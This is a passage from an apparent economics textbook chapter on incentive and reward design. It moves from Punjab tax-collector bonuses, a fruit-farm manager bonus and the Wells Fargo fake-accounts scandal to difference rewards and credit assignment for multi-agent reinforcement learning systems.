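The lotteries make it fairly certain that the rewards caused the increases in revenue, but they are much weaker evidence of how collectors would treat taxpayers under a permanent scheme. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the resentment historically associated with tax farming might take more than two years to appear. After ten years of paying higher bribes, owners may be angrier, or more of them may have decided to pay the tax instead.

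A permanent scheme would also change the collectors' incentives. During the trial, the benchmarks used revenue from two to four years earlier, so a team could collect more without raising its own target much. If the scheme continued, higher collections would eventually raise the target for whoever held the circle. Inspectors usually move every two or three years, so most would leave before their targets rose, and their successors would face the harder targets.

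A collector can add an old building to the register only once, so some of the gain came from a backlog that would shrink. Collectors would still have some properties to add or update, since the survey suggests that 1 to 2 percent of properties are new each year and that owners renovate or change the use of another 2 percent.

The trial also lasted only two years and mostly involved people who had taken the job before the bonuses existed. If a good circle regularly doubled an inspector's pay, he might bribe his superiors to assign him to it, and people who are good at extracting money from taxpayers might be more eager to apply. The trial could not measure how large these effects would be.

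Khan and colleagues suggest using strong bonuses for short periods when the government most needs information, such as during a general revaluation, and combining them with better audits and penalties for collusion. In their model, penalizing either the collector or the property owner makes collusion more likely to break down. Where collusion survives, a heavier penalty on the collector raises the bribe, as a bonus does, because the owner has to compensate him for the risk. A heavier penalty on the owner lowers the bribe because hiding the tax is then worth less to him.

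## A fruit farm and Wells Fargo: managers paid on their own unit

The bonuses in Punjab went to the staff who assessed the tax, but firms often pay a manager for what his subordinates produce. He can then earn more by helping them, pushing them harder or replacing them. On a British fruit farm, this kind of pay raised productivity, and the figures were hard to fake. At Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, sales goals for branches led thousands of employees to open accounts that customers had not asked for.

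### A bonus based on the pickers' average

In *Incentives for Managers and Inequality Among Workers* (2006, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2007), Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul describe an experiment they ran in 2003 at a leading British producer of soft fruit. The pickers were students from Eastern Europe who lived on the farm for the season, and the farm paid them by the kilo. Ten field managers each assigned rows to about twenty pickers and replaced their full crates. A picker who waits five minutes in every hour for a crate loses 8 percent of his output. A general manager decided each day who would pick, who would do other work such as weeding, and who would have no work.

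For the first 44 days of the peak season, all the managers earned a fixed wage. On 27 June the farm added a daily bonus based on the average number of kilos per hour that the workers in a field picked. The bonus started at a threshold and rose faster as the average increased. The managers in the field shared it equally, and the general manager received one and a half times a manager's share from every field. Individual managers earned the bonus on 20 to 50 percent of the occasions when they could have. It raised their hourly pay by 7 percent on average, and by 25 percent when they earned it.

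Average productivity rose by 21 percent, and the spread in productivity among pickers relative to the average (the coefficient of variation) rose by 38 percent.

Every manager switched to the new pay on the same day, because managers left on a fixed wage might have been discouraged. There was therefore no comparison group that season, and some other change in late June could have raised productivity. But in 2004, when the farm paid fixed wages throughout, productivity did not jump at that date. The bonus also had its largest effect, close to 60 percent, in fields at the start of their season, when the threshold was easy to reach. It had no effect in fields at the end of their season, when the plants had little fruit left and managers had almost no chance of earning it. These results make it likely that the bonus caused the increase, at least on this farm.

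### Helping the fast and dropping the slow

A manager paid on the average picking rate has a reason to serve the fastest pickers first. Suppose one worker picks 12 kilos an hour and another picks 6. If each waits five minutes for a crate, the first picks 1 kilo less and the second half a kilo less. Bandiera and colleagues found that the most able pickers became faster after the bonus began, while the others stayed the same or slowed down. They had no record of which rows the managers gave to whom, so they inferred the managers' favouritism from this pattern.

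The general manager could also raise average productivity by leaving out slow pickers. Of the 197 workers in the study, 67 never picked again after the bonus began. Average productivity rose by 25 percent, unadjusted for field conditions. Bandiera and colleagues calculate that it would have risen by only 7.5 to 11.1 percent if he had kept choosing workers as before, so selection accounts for at least half of the increase. The wider spread in productivity came almost entirely from the extra help that managers gave the most able workers.

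Dropping a slow picker raises the average even if nobody picks any faster. This saved the owner money, though it might look like a way to game the bonus. The farm set the rate per kilo so that an average picker earned a fixed hourly wage, so a higher average made each kilo cheaper to pick.

### Why the bonus was hard to game

The farm recorded each worker's fruit electronically, so a manager could not simply report more than his workers had picked. He also did not choose his field or his pickers. The amount of fruit depended on earlier years' planting, and the farm had set the picking order at the start of the season.

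Managers could have hurried the pickers and let more fruit get bruised. To prevent this, the farm withheld the bonus if damaged or wrongly graded fruit rose more than 2 percent above a set norm. The general manager could also have paid pickers more per kilo to make them work faster, but the owner would have noticed the higher wage bill. Instead, the rate per kilo fell by 23 percent.

Much of the harm fell on the pickers. Those who kept picking gathered 22 percent more per hour but earned about the same hourly, because the farm now paid less per kilo. The average worker's chance of picking on a given day dropped from 44 to 25 percent, and the odds of having no work at all rose by a quarter. Workers could not easily leave for a better employer, because the agency that issued their permits had to approve any move to another farm.

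Harvesting the same crop with less labour was a real saving, but most of it went to the owner, whose wage bill fell by far more than the bonuses cost. Judged by his values, the measure had little distortion. The gain would be smaller for someone who also counted the pickers' lost work. Bandiera and colleagues add that wider inequality might eventually make workers less willing to cooperate, an effect that one season was too short to show.

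### Run it like you own it

Wells Fargo gave the heads of its businesses far more freedom than the fruit farm gave its managers. The bank's motto for them was "run it like you own it", and each business had its own risk and personnel staff. Carrie Tolstedt led the Community Bank, which ran the branches, from 2007 to 2016.

Four independent directors later investigated what had happened there, with the help of the law firm Shearman & Sterling. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) presents their findings, which draw on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. The directors had a stake in how the report was received. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) points out that they released it two weeks before a shareholders' meeting, when the voting adviser ISS had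 already recommended voting against all four of them. They criticised Tolstedt, who declined an interview on legal advice, much more harshly than they criticised the board. But the internal emails and figures they published are damaging to the whole bank.

The bank's strategy was cross-selling, or persuading customers who had one product, such as a checking account, to take others. It measured performance mainly by the number of products sold. Tolstedt and her finance chief, Matthew Raphaelson, set goals for the Community Bank, and managers passed them down through the regions to the branches. People called the goals "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half of the regions to meet them. Daily and monthly reports ranked regions and districts against one another, which added tournament pressure like that among Chinese local officials.

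Each new goal was based on the previous year's sales, including accounts that nobody used. Suppose a branch's customers want 1,000 new accounts every year, and its goal starts at 1,000 and rises by 5 percent a year. After five increases, the goal is 1,276, which the branch can meet only by opening 276 accounts that nobody wants.

The bonuses for branch staff were small. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Employees who admitted misconduct seldom mentioned this money and usually blamed pressure from their managers. Employees who missed a goal could get a poor review, be embarrassed in public or, in some cases, be fired. In Los Angeles, district managers in costumes formed two lines, and each manager had to run between them to a whiteboard and report the number of sales.

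Many employees began by signing up their own families. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. Others talked customers into second checking accounts they did not need, or opened accounts without asking. Because the bank raised its daily targets every January, some bankers held back December's new accounts until the new year, just as Holmström's salesperson moves her sales into the month where they count most.

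### More measures, more ways to cheat

The Community Bank's leaders knew that product counts could mislead them. In 2004 Tolstedt wrote that paying bankers for daily sales alone was asking for trouble. The bank tracked the share of new accounts that received a real deposit, and from 2010 district managers could lose part of their bonus if that share fell below 85 percent.

Some bankers responded by moving a customer's money from an old account into a new one, or by depositing their own money and taking it out again. The bank called this simulated funding. It also surveyed customers about service, so some employees entered false phone numbers or their own email addresses for customers who might complain. In one branch, at least 192 customers' phone numbers were deleted as a result. The bank had added measures that the employees under review could alter, whereas a manager on the fruit farm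 could not change the weight of a picker's fruit.

Even an honest manager could treat the quality standard as permission to make bad sales up to the limit. Pam Conboy took Arizona from last place to first in the regional sales rankings within two years. She told a district manager to keep the share of funded accounts above the 87.5 percent guideline, and warned him that aiming for 100 percent would mean missing sales. Tolstedt held her up as a model, and other regional leaders went to Arizona to study her methods. Rankings can spread bad practices this way because managers copy whoever ranks highest.

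Witnesses said Raphaelson thought it was worth selling ten low-quality accounts to get one good one. He also told the bank's chief risk officer that he kept in mind a remark by the investor Charlie Munger: "Low goals do cause lower performance and high goals increase the percentage of cheating."

### Why the bank's own controls failed

Internal investigators had noticed the problem early. A 2004 memorandum recorded 63 cases of sales manipulation in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. The bank responded with more training and dismissals, but kept raising its sales goals until 2013.

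The Community Bank's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported to Tolstedt, whose sales model she was supposed to question. She had only a secondary reporting line to the corporate risk staff. Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer of the whole bank, could try to persuade Tolstedt but could not give her orders. When the West Coast's regional head told Loughlin about unrealistic goals in 2012, Tolstedt instructed the regional head to stop talking to him.

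Other departments each had part of the evidence. Personnel staff had records of the dismissals but no system for combining them. Lawyers handled each complaint or lawsuit separately, and auditors found most of the controls effective without asking why employees kept breaking the rules. Until 2015, the bank also counted customers as harmed only if they lost money, for example through fees, and wrongly believed that none had. Opening an account without permission could therefore seem a minor offence.

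The board depended on the same managers for information. In May 2015 its risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals across the Community Bank. Tolstedt's presentation mentioned 230, although the Community Bank had dismissed 1,327 people for sales violations in 2014 alone. The directors say they learned the full figure only from the September 2016 settlements. By then the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees in just over five years.

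In those settlements, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to two federal regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's order identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers might not have authorised and that employees might have funded by moving customers' money. With credit cards included, as many as 2.1 million accounts may have been unauthorised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. Both figures are upper estimates because the bank's consultants identified suspicious patterns but could not confirm what each customer had agreed to.

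### A few bad employees?

John Stumpf, the chief executive, blamed the misconduct on individual employees. In May 2015 he wrote to a colleague that only about 1 percent of employees lost their jobs for gaming the system, and concluded, "This is not systemic." He added that two thirds of those cases involved things like changing phone numbers. This seems to have reassured him, even though such changes corrupted the customer surveys he relied on as evidence that the branches were doing well.

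Some evidence supports his defence. Most employees were never caught doing anything wrong, and some regions had far fewer problems than others. Shearman & Sterling reviewed 1,341 records of employees who had left after investigations, and found only nine in which someone accused a district manager of explicitly ordering misconduct. The lawyers chose these records to look for managers' involvement, so they are not a representative sample. Junior employees more often said that their own branch managers had directed the misconduct.

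But the defence cannot easily explain why misconduct rose and fell as it did.

| Quarter | Allegations of sales misconduct | Dismissals and resignations after investigation |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2007 | 288 | 61 |
| October–December 2013 | 1,469 | 447 |
| January–March 2016 | 958 | 162 |

The bank grew during this period, but allegations per employee still nearly tripled between 2007 and the peak, and dismissals and resignations per employee quadrupled. Misconduct increased as the goals became harder to meet, and declined after the bank began to lower them in 2013. The decline could also have come from closer monitoring of staff, which followed the *Los Angeles Times*'s exposure of the practices in late 2013. However, the share of new accounts that received a real deposit, which does not depend on accusations, fits the same pattern. It fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80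 percent in 2012, then rose above 95 percent by 2016. It was also lower than usual every January from 2008, when the bank raised its daily targets.

The 1 percent figure is weak evidence too. It covers only employees who were caught, and the bank was dismissing a new group of them every year. Employees who moved between branches took the methods with them. The number of offenders grew as the goals rose, probably because the goals were changing how ordinary employees behaved rather than because the bank kept hiring more dishonest people.

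The bank eventually gave up this defence. In February 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It admitted that pressuring employees to meet unrealistic goals had led thousands of them to provide millions of accounts or products without customers' consent or under false pretences.

### What it cost the rest of the bank

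The suspect accounts added almost nothing to the bank's prized count of products per household, which it reported as 6.16 in late 2013. Consultants found that removing all the unfunded accounts, possible cases of simulated funding and suspect credit cards would have lowered this figure by at most 0.04 in any quarter. Many low-quality accounts also cost the bank money to open and maintain.

The direct fees were often small as well. Of the accounts that customers never funded, 1.7 percent incurred fees or charges that the bank did not reverse. But employees had used people's personal information without permission, which harmed customers even when it cost them nothing. The false accounts also hurt the bank's other businesses by damaging the brand they shared. A customer who discovers a false account may take his mortgage elsewhere, and that loss will not appear in the branch's sales figures.

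Regulators made the spillover much larger. In *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. The limit, which Schroeder and Anand of Reuters report as $1.95 trillion, applied to the whole company, including businesses that had never taken part in the branch sales campaigns. The Federal Reserve (2025) removed the limit on 3 June 2025, after more than seven years, and the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026.

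The bank also took back about $69 million in pay from Stumpf and about $66 million from Tolstedt, mostly in shares and options. Hill (2026), in *Wells Fargo Beats Ex-CEO's $34M Back-Pay Lawsuit*, reports that the bank defeated a lawsuit by Stumpf's successor, Timothy Sloan, who said it had wrongly withheld his pay. Pay that a manager can lose years later gives him a reason to consider long-term results, but only if he expects the bank to take it. Tolstedt had little reason to expect this while Stumpf was calling her the best banker in America.

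Wells Fargo abolished product sales goals in its branches from October 2016. The new pay plan gave staff a larger fixed salary and based their bonuses on customer service. The bank moved 4,100 risk employees from its businesses to the central risk department that year, so they no longer answered to the people they were checking. It also began emailing customers soon after an account was opened to confirm that they had authorised it. These emails give the bank evidence from someone who gains nothing from the sale, provided the address belongs to the customer.

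### When honest units overcharge each other

Paying the Community Bank only for its profit would have made empty accounts less attractive, because they cost money. But profit is also a poor measure when one unit of a firm supplies another, even if everyone is honest. The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed this problem in *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956). A transfer price is what one unit charges another for something they trade inside the firm.

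Suppose that one unit makes a part for 2 and another sells it to customers at no further cost. If the selling unit charges p, customers buy q parts, where p = 10 − q. The two units together earn

(10 − q − 2)q = (8 − q)q,

which is greatest at q = 4. The price is then 6 and the joint profit is 16.

Now suppose that each manager's pay depends on his own unit's profit, and the supplying unit sets the transfer price, t. The selling unit earns (10 − q − t)q, so it buys (10 − t)/2 parts. The supplier knows this and chooses t to maximise its own profit, which is

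(t − 2)(10 − t)/2.

This is greatest at t = 6. The selling unit treats 6 as its cost and adds its own margin, so customers pay 8 and buy only two parts. Both managers have done what their pay encourages, and the firm makes a quarter less profit than it could have.

| Transfer price | Parts sold | Price to customers | Supplier's profit | Seller's profit | Joint profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
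| 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 8 |

The last column shows how much more customers would have been willing to pay than they paid. Customers lose 6 when the transfer price rises from 2 to 6, which is more than the firm loses.

Hirshleifer's solution was to set the transfer price equal to the supplier's marginal cost, the cost of making one more part. (If outside firms compete to sell the same part, the company should use the market price instead, and the supplier's profit is then some indication of its performance.) At a price of 2, the selling unit buys four parts and the joint profit returns to 16. But the supplier earns nothing, however well its manager runs it. An executive who judged units by profit might close the supplier, even though the selling unit needs the part to have anything to sell.

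Headquarters could judge the supplier's manager by his costs instead. But if the transfer price always follows the actual cost, he gains nothing by cutting that cost. If headquarters fixes the price at 2 for a year and he cuts the cost to 1, his unit earns 4 and the two units together earn 20, close to the maximum of 20.25. He will be less eager to cut costs if he expects headquarters to lower the price to 1 the following year.

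The selling unit could also pay the supplier a fixed fee of 8 a year plus 2 for each part. It would still buy four parts, and each unit would earn 8. The fee only divides the profit between the units, like the grain farm's fixed rent. Headquarters still needs to know what the part costs, since a supplier paid on its own profit would gain by claiming a cost of 6.

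## Software agents that learn from local rewards

The designer of a system of software agents chooses what each agent will pursue, whereas headquarters in the transfer-price example could only adjust the pay of managers who already wanted money and knew their own costs. The agents may be routers that split internet traffic, robots in a warehouse, or language models that each do part of a job. Each agent tries actions, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers, a process called reinforcement learning. The designer can also rerun the system with a different reward, while the government of Punjab needed a lottery and two years to compare three bonus schemes.

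Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, observed that the designer of software agents controls their entire "psychology". A software agent does not get tired, fear a bad harvest or plan to go home with a fortune unless the designer writes these things into its reward. This removes the dislike of effort and risk that caused much of the trouble in the basic model. The designer still has to find rewards that lead separate agents to serve the whole system.

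### What one more boat adds

Suppose programs steer ten fishing boats on one lake. If x boats go out, each catches 10 − x, so the total catch, G, is x(10 − x). The principal wants to maximize G.

If each program's reward is its own boat's catch, it sends the boat out as long as 10 − x is positive. Nine boats go out and catch 9 in total. The ninth boat catches 1 but lowers the catch of each of the other eight by 1, and its program's reward doesn't include that loss.

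The difference reward includes it. For agent i, it is

D = G(all agents) − G(agent i removed or set to a default action).

For a boat that is one of x on the lake, this is

x(10 − x) − (x − 1)(11 − x) = 11 − 2x.

| Boats on the lake | Total catch | Each boat's own catch | Each boat's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 24 | 4 | −1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | −7 |

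Under the difference reward, boats stop going out at five, and the total catch is 25, the highest possible.

The five boats receive rewards of 1 each, which add up to only 5 of the catch of 25. In other systems the rewards add up to more than G. If two robots must work together to lift a crate worth 10, removing either one loses the 10, so each has a difference reward of 10 and the total is 20. A firm that paid its managers this way would need an outsider to keep the surplus or cover the shortfall, much like the one who makes bonuses work in Holmström's teams. A software designer doesn't need such an outsider because nobody has to pay the agents' rewards.

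### Improvements that lead to the right place

The second term of D does not depend on agent i's action, so when agent i alone changes its action, D changes by exactly as much as G. This makes the boats' situation a potential game, meaning that some function P changes by the same amount as any agent's reward whenever that agent alone changes its action. If the agents have a finite number of actions and adjust one at a time, every improvement raises P, so they can never return to an earlier combination of actions and must eventually stop changing.

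Agents can still settle on a poor total, however. Boats that earn their own catch are also in a potential game, but their P is 9 + 8 + … + (10 − x), which is greatest when nine or ten boats are out. They settle just as reliably, but at nearly the worst total. The difference reward helps because it makes G itself the potential.

Even then, the agents may stop at a point where no single agent can raise G but several together could. They can also fail to settle if they all adjust at once. For example, ten programs that each find an empty lake may all send their boats out, earn −9 each, and stay in port the next day. Designers usually deal with this by making the agents learn slowly and choose partly at random.

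### Groves's payments

Economists had reached much the same formula while studying how to pay managers. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) considered a conglomerate whose head coordinates semi-autonomous units, and looked for pay rules that would lead the units' managers to report accurate information and make the best decisions for the whole firm.

*On Learnable Mechanism Design* (Parkes, 2004) explains the rule. Each agent reports what every possible decision is worth to it, and the principal picks the decision with the highest reported total. Each agent then receives the total value the others reported for that decision, minus an amount that its own report cannot affect. The agent also gets its own value from the decision, so it ends up with the total value minus that amount. Telling the truth is therefore its best choice, whatever the others report.

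In the best-known version, the amount subtracted is the total that the others could have reached without the agent. The agent's gain then equals its difference reward. Suppose two units want the same machine, which is worth 8 to the first and 5 to the second. The first unit gets the machine and pays 5, because that is what the second unit loses. It gains 3, which is the total with it (8) minus the total without it (5). If the second unit had claimed a value of 9 to get the machine, it would have paid 8 for something worth 5 to it. Under this rule, the supplying unit in the transfer-price example would gain nothing by claiming a cost of 6, because its reward would rise and fall with the joint profit.

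Sharing the firm's profit also encourages honesty, but less reliably than Groves's scheme. According to *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, if managers do not mind effort, telling the truth is each manager's best choice under Groves's scheme whatever the others do, but under profit sharing only if the others tell the truth too.

Wolpert and Tumer thought that software designers did not need payments to keep agents honest, because the designers decide what the agents pursue. That holds when one designer builds the whole system. Parkes was concerned with open networks, where programs act for different people and businesses and each may gain by misreporting. He also noted that economists usually assume agents already play their best strategies, but simple programs have to learn them. He therefore proposed combining Groves's payments with the difference reward, and tried this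 on a small auction and a congestion problem.

### Detecting one's own effect

The global reward G would also give the boats the right incentive, since G and D always rise or fall together when one boat changes its action. Software agents have no reason to free-ride, because each can receive all of G and loses nothing by making an effort. But each agent still has to work out from G whether its own action helped.

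Suppose that luck gives each of n agents' contributions a variance of 1, and that the better of two actions adds 1 to G. An agent tries each action m times and compares the average values of G. The difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2n/m), so reducing the error to half of the true difference takes m = 8n trials of each action. A single agent needs 8 trials of each, an agent in a group of ten needs 80, and an agent in a group of a hundred needs 800. If the contributions simply add up, the difference reward removes the other agents' luck from each agent's reward, and 8 trials are enough however many agents there are. Noise in the total therefore slows learning, in addition to the risk it imposed on managers in the basic model.

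*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) defines the two requirements precisely. Alignment means that when one agent alone changes what it does, its reward rises if and only if the global reward, G, rises. Learnability measures how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own actions compared with everyone else's. In a large system, G is hard to learn from even though it is perfectly aligned, while a boat's own catch is easy to learn from but badly aligned.

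Rewards that add up to G can still produce a bad result for the system, even though any change that benefits every agent must also benefit the system. The boats' own catches add up exactly to the total catch, and they still lead nine boats onto the lake.

### The crowded bar

Wolpert and colleagues tested these ideas on a problem that the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. As *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes it, people decide each week whether to go to a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only if attendance stays below a threshold. They cannot talk beforehand and can only predict attendance from past weeks. If most of them expect low attendance, they go and the bar becomes crowded.

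In the modified version, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights every week. A night with y agents is worth y·e^(−y/6) to the system, which is greatest when six agents come. Each agent keeps an estimate of its reward for each night and updates that night's estimate after every visit. It picks nights at random but favours those with high estimates, more strongly as time passes.

Wolpert and colleagues compared three rewards: a local reward that divided a night's value equally among the agents who came, a global reward equal to the value of the whole week, and the difference reward. They tested one version in which all seven nights had value and another in which only one did. The table shows the week's value after 2,000 weeks in a typical run of the seven-night version, and how long the agents took to reach the best result in each version.

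| Reward | Value of the week | Time to best result, seven nights | Time to best result, one night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the night's value | 3.25 | Never | Never |
| Value of the whole week | 6.01 | 6,500 weeks | 1,250 weeks |
| Difference reward | 13.05 | Under 220 weeks | About 250 weeks |

With the local reward, results were poor and got worse over time. An agent's equal share, e^(−y/6), is always larger on a less crowded night, so the agents spread out until about 24 came each night, which was far too many.

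The difference reward led to an arrangement that would be harder to find by common sense. Six agents came on each of six nights, and the other 132 came on the seventh. An agent on the crowded night adds almost nothing to the week's value, but it stays there because moving to a night with six agents would lower that value by about 0.03. If the agents were human guests who shared each night's value equally, 36 of them would get 0.37 each and 132 would get almost nothing. With an even spread, everyone would get about 0.02. The first arrangement is much better by the designers' measure, which counts only the total.

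The effect of adding agents matched the theory. In the one-night version, the global reward worked well with few agents, but its results after 2,000 weeks were worse the more agents there were. Results with the difference reward hardly changed, and the local reward did badly with any number of agents. In the seven-night version, the difference reward was about 11 times as learnable as the global one. It also required less communication, because each agent needed only the attendance on its own night.

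This test favoured the difference reward, since its inventors had built the simulated bar and knew exactly how attendance determined value. Wolpert and Tumer (2001) reported in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* that further variants did even better than the original. They also found that these rewards substantially outperformed perhaps the most natural way of following economists' advice to charge agents for their side effects.

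### Mixing local and global rewards

Designers often start with a global reward, a single score for the whole group, because it is easy to define. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a score can be trivial to define even when nobody knows how to divide it fairly among the agents. When results from each agent's own domain are also available, the designer can use them alongside the global reward.

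In *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020) tested global and local rewards for routers on simulated internet traffic. The goal was to keep the busiest link in the network as lightly loaded as possible. The global reward depended on the busiest link anywhere, while a simple local reward depended on the busiest link attached to the router. A broader local reward covered every link that the router's traffic could use further along. The researchers ran each combination ten times on three networks and recorded how often the routers settled on a stable policy.

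| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Local, attached links only | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Global plus broader local | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| Global plus broader local, with the local part fading out | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The simple local reward beat the global one, but it did not cover every link. In most of the failed runs on the simple network, the most or least loaded link was one step beyond the nearest learning router, so no router's local reward included it. Gradually removing the local part lets the routers learn first from a clear signal and later from the result the designer wants. However, this needed careful tuning, and Mao and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. With ten runs each, a difference of 10 or 20 percentage points could easily be luck.

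### A map of who affects whom

Most agents in a large system affect only a few others at any moment. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) describes a method that uses this to decide which rewards an agent should learn from. The method keeps every agent's local reward separate and adds a map of which agents can affect which others. If one agent's action can affect another only after five steps, through agents in between, the method leaves out the other agent's rewards during those five steps because the action could not have influenced them. It counts later rewards in full. China's central government used a cruder version of this approach when it held upstream provinces responsible for pollution at their borders.

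An agent learns only from its own reward if the map connects no agents, and from the total reward if the map connects all of them all the time. Le and Ta calculated upper limits on how much experience the agents need. If N agents do not affect one another, the limit grows with N² under their method and with N³ under the usual global one, so for a hundred such agents it would be a hundredth as high. If all the agents affect one another, the map does not lower the limit.

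Someone has to work out which agents affect one another. One program learns this by trying to predict a neighbour's action from the change in an agent's own situation. If knowing the change reduces the uncertainty about the neighbour's action by more than 10 percent, the program counts the neighbour as having affected the agent.

Le and Ta tested the method on foraging games, in which agents move around a grid collecting food and may need to work together to pick up an item. When there were many agents, local rewards often led to faster learning than global ones, because each agent could see the results of its own actions. But where the task required cooperation, agents with local rewards could settle on poor behaviour, while the global reward led to good results more slowly. These comparisons use the average of the middle half of scores across six foraging games, with two standard learning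 algorithms.

| Algorithm | Local rewards | Global reward | Local rewards with a learned map |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, in which each agent learns from its own observations | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO, in which agents share information during training | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The learned map worked almost as well as one Le and Ta drew by hand, which connected each agent to at most two others within two squares. Foraging suits this approach because an agent can see who is close enough to matter. On SMAClite, a simplified version of combat in the video game StarCraft, the learned map did not improve results. The method assumes that an agent can tell from its own surroundings who might affect it next. The learned version also accounts only for the effects of neighbours' actions, not those of their position or state.

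### Rewards that agents learn for themselves

The designer could avoid much of this work if each agent learned its own extra reward. Akella (2025) tested this idea in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* with three agents that had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. A small neural network computed each agent's extra reward from that agent's own observations. After 5,000 rounds of training, these agents scored −24.2 on average, while agents without the learned rewards scored −23.2, a difference that was not statistically significant.

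Agents that shared information during training scored 1.9. Akella presents this gap of 26 points as evidence that central coordination is necessary, but an experiment with one task and three random starting points cannot support so general a conclusion. The scores are also hard to interpret. The reward included a bonus for covering landmarks, yet the agents with the best score covered only 0.27 landmarks on average, while the others covered 0.89 and 0.96.

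The smaller finding, that learned local rewards didn't help, is plausible because a reward that an agent builds from its own observations cannot include effects on others that the agent never observes. Calculating the boat's difference reward requires the number of boats on the lake, and learning from its own catches cannot fully replace that number if catches also vary with the weather.

### Working out what would have happened

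To calculate a difference reward, the designer needs to know what the result would have been without the agent. In the bar problem, the designer can calculate this with a formula. In most systems, the designer must rerun the task or estimate the outcome separately for each agent.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does this for two language models, a Thinker that works on a problem and a Solver that reads the Thinker's output and gives the answer. The Solver also answers each question without that output, and the Thinker's credit is the joint score minus the Solver's score when working alone. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker earns 1 when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 when it does the reverse, and 0 when it makes no difference. Under a shared reward, it would also earn 1 for questions that the Solver could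 answer without help.

Removing an agent can also put the others in a situation they have never encountered. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system in which several agents each examine one region of a medical image and another agent combines their findings into a report. To find out what one regional agent contributes, the system deletes its findings, has the report rewritten, and measures how much the score drops. In normal use the combining agent always receives all the findings, so the drop depends partly on how well it handles missing ones. A useful regional agent may get little credit because the combining agent guesses the missing findings well, or too much because it handles the gap badly.

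Replacing the agent's action with a typical one often creates a more familiar situation than removing the action. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Xie, 2025) describes an earlier method, COMA, that does this without rerunning the task. COMA trains a neural network to predict results, then compares the prediction for the action the agent took with the average prediction for the actions it might have taken. This takes little computation once the network is trained, but the credit is only as accurate as the network's predictions.

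### Work that needs several agents

A difference reward measures the effect of changing one agent at a time, so it misses actions that matter only in combination. Suppose two robots are rewarded only if they lift a crate together, and neither is trying. If one starts to lift, nothing happens, so its difference reward stays at zero and it has no reason to continue. The robots can discover the solution only if both try at once. If each tries a tenth of the time at random, both will try together about one time in 100. If the crate needs five robots, all five will try together about one time in 100,000.

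*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) addresses tasks in which the team receives no reward until a minimum number of agents coordinate. It adds task-independent rewards for coordinated exploration, so the agents can start learning before their first success.

The opposite problem arises when agents can replace each other. If either robot could lift the crate alone and both are lifting, removing one changes nothing, so each has a difference reward of zero. That is correct if only one robot is deciding whether to leave, since the other can lift the crate without it. But if both respond by leaving, the crate stays on the ground.

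The Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint result that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, would credit each robot with 5 in both examples. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount by which the result rises when that agent joins, taken over every order in which the agents could join one by one. Ten agents can join in 3,628,800 orders, so exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as agents are added, and approximations lose some of the Shapley value's properties.

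Zhao and Xie propose a compromise between individual and group credit. In their example, a warehouse robot carries a fridge with two others and a backpack by itself, so it deserves credit both as one of three and on its own. Their method compares the predicted result of what the agents did with three alternatives. The first replaces only the robot's own action, the second replaces the actions of the robots whose behaviour is closely linked to its own, and the third replaces everyone's. The method learns how much weight to give each comparison in each situation. They report that it outperformed earlier methods in StarCraft battles, especially the harder ones, and that leaving out any of the three comparisons made it perform worse.

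### Agents with different owners

The language models in both systems above work toward a single score, so their designer can give each one whatever reward works best. If the ten boats belonged to different owners who kept their own catch, nobody could simply replace their rewards with the difference reward, but the owners could sign a binding contract.

Suppose the contract requires each boat that goes out to pay 1 to every boat already on the lake, because its arrival lowers each of their catches by 1. The fifth boat catches 5 and pays 4, so it keeps 1. A sixth would catch 4 and pay 5, so it stays in port. The payments fully compensate the first four boats for later arrivals, leaving them with 9, 7, 5 and 3. The total catch of 25 is the highest possible, and all of it is divided among the owners.

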